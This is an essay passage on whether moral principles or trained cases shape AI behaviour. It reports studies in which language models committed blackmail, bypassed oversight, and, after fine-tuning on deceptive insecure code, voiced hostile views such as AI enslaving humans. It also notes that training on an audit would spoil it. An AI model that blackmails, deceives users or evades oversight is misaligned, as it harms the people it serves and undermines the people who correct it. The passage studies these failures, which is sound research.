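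A third set of examples reversed the roles. The user faced a dilemma, such as whether to bypass oversight for a reasonable purpose, and the model gave advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. The table shows the trained models' average rate of misbehavior across the three tests. Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
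|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar cases with the right action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar cases with ethical reasoning as well | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Training on cases like the tests could therefore bring the rate of misbehaviour on them close to zero, but it did not improve the model's results on a separate automated audit of many other kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did best on the audit. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on cases like the tests and almost never committed blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

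Documents and stories helped too. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on generated documents about the constitution and on fiction about AIs that behave well, with narration explaining why the characters act as they do. None of this material was about blackmail, yet training on a large set of it cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later training by reward.

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in this test. Haiku 4.5 had also trained on cases like the test, so its perfect score is weak evidence of general improvement, and the later models' scores are better evidence. All these results come from Anthropic's work on its own models. Kutasov and colleagues also say they do not fully understand why some of the methods work.

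Training on explanations and documents also changes a model's weights, and the trained model need not look up a principle when it acts. The results are therefore compatible with moral network theory, even though a defender of rules might conclude from them that principles succeeded where cases failed. But any result of training a network would be compatible with the theory, so these results support it only where it gave us reason to expect one outcome over another.

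As with the sonar network, variety mattered more than quantity. Training on 3 million tokens of varied advice helped more on the audit than training on 85 million tokens of similar cases. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools to training conversations that didn't need them. The models then improved faster on the tests, which again suggests that variety matters.

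The value of explanations fits Clark's view that words help people see patterns. It is harder to square with Churchland's low opinion of stated rules. A sentence such as "this is wrong because she agreed only after he lied to her" identifies the feature that matters, which the surgery network could not learn from a single correction. The sentence also gives a language model many training targets instead of the one it would get from a bare verdict, and this may help the model much as subcase training helped Guarini's network.

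However, the reasons may not have caused the difference. The model had written the answers in the bare cases itself, and it already resisted temptation 78% of the time. If we treat resisting as a single choice, the loss on such an example is −ln 0.78, or only 0.25, so the model had little to learn from it. Answers written under an extra instruction were less like what the model would have written without it, so it probably learned more from them. In a related result, Kutasov and colleagues reduced misbehaviour further by putting an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved answers during training, presumably because this made good behaviour more surprising.

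The advice examples also differed from the cases in the situations they covered and the role they gave the model, not only in their reasoning. A fairer test would keep the cases and answer lengths the same but replace the good explanations with irrelevant ones. If the benefit disappeared, it probably came from the content of the explanations.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Although good behaviour learned from narrow cases spread poorly in these experiments, bad behaviour can spread widely. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user wanted ordinary programming help and the assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. The examples did not discuss ethics. Afterwards the model gave harmful or hostile answers to selected unrelated questions about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave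 humans. The original model gave no such answers to the same questions.

This is hard to explain if the model stores its principles separately. Somebody who adopts the rule "put flaws in code" has no reason to change her mind about slavery. But in a network, a correction can spread to other cases, as it did in the surgery example. The theory therefore gives some reason to expect broad effects, though nobody could have used it to predict this particular effect.

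The theory's usual explanation, that the network treats similar situations alike, does not fit very well either, because a request for code is not much like a question about the future of humanity. But the same kind of speaker would give both answers. Betley and colleagues found support for this in a second set of examples, in which the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The assistant wrote the same code, but this time it was not deceiving anyone, and training on these examples did not make the model hostile.

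Later in 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause in the models' internal activity. They found a feature that was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and grew stronger after training on bad examples. Strengthening it artificially made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it improved a misbehaving one. Training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

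This is better evidence for prototypes than either training result alone, because the researchers changed the internal activity and the conduct changed. But these are prototypes of characters, whereas Churchland mainly described prototypes of situations, such as cruelty or a fair division. Kutasov and colleagues' results also suggest prototypes of characters. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when a test scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, and the researchers suspect that it was falling back on the AIs it had read about in science fiction. If so, Stenseke was right to put character at the centre of design, though a language model acquires its characters from text as well as from practice.

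The findings also explain why the advice to train a model on cases is incomplete. An example can teach a model what to do in a situation, what kind of agent does such things, or both, and the developer can't tell which from the example alone. A care robot that learned from its ratings to tell small lies to keep its user calm might become gentler, or more willing to deceive the user's doctor.

### What designers lose and gain

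Developers who give up written rules lose an easy way to inspect their machine. Dargasz could display her robot's two reasons and their order, and see which one had governed each step. Stenseke could read each agent's courage as a number, but he warns that a large network might be as hard to understand as a human brain. Probes and steering reveal part of what a language model has learned, but far less than a complete list of its reasons.

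Corrections are more predictable in the hybrid design than in a trained network, but they can't teach the robot a concept that its designers left out. One complaint changes only one ranking, so the developer knows what she has changed. Correcting a trained network may also change its behavior in cases that nobody thought of, for better or worse, so the developer has to test widely to find out what else changed. Dividing the machine into parts helps less than one might expect. When Dargasz moved the person blocking one bridge to the other bridge, retraining the part that guarded the bridges stopped the robot from pushing anyone, but it then reached its destination in only 586 of 1,000 runs, so she had to retrain the delivery network as well.

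Designers gain coverage of new cases. Models trained on documents about Anthropic's constitution behaved better in the blackmail scenario, even though the constitution does not mention it. A list of prohibitions could not do the same, as the false police tip showed. But nobody knows exactly how far the coverage extends, so developers need audits that differ as much as possible from the training. If they trained on the audit itself, the score would improve, but they could no longer rely on it to detect problems.

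Accountability is weakest when models write the training examples. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted the dilemmas for the advice examples, answered them, and rewrote its answers to fit the constitution. Misbehaviour in the trained model was 19% without the rewriting and 1% with it, so the standard in the constitution mattered a great deal. People at Anthropic are accountable for the constitution, but no person chose most of the individual answers. In Baum and colleagues' design, a person can give each correction with a reason, and a developer could easily record who gave it.

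The care robot's developer can use different routes for different decisions. She could train a network on varied, well-explained cases to recognise when a missed dose is dangerous, since no list of rules will do that well. The robot could then decide whom to tell using a few ranked reasons that the user and her daughter can read. If it doesn't report a missed heart tablet, the daughter can find out whether it failed to recognise the danger or ranked privacy above it. In the first case the developer needs better training cases, and in the second the family needs to discuss the ranking.
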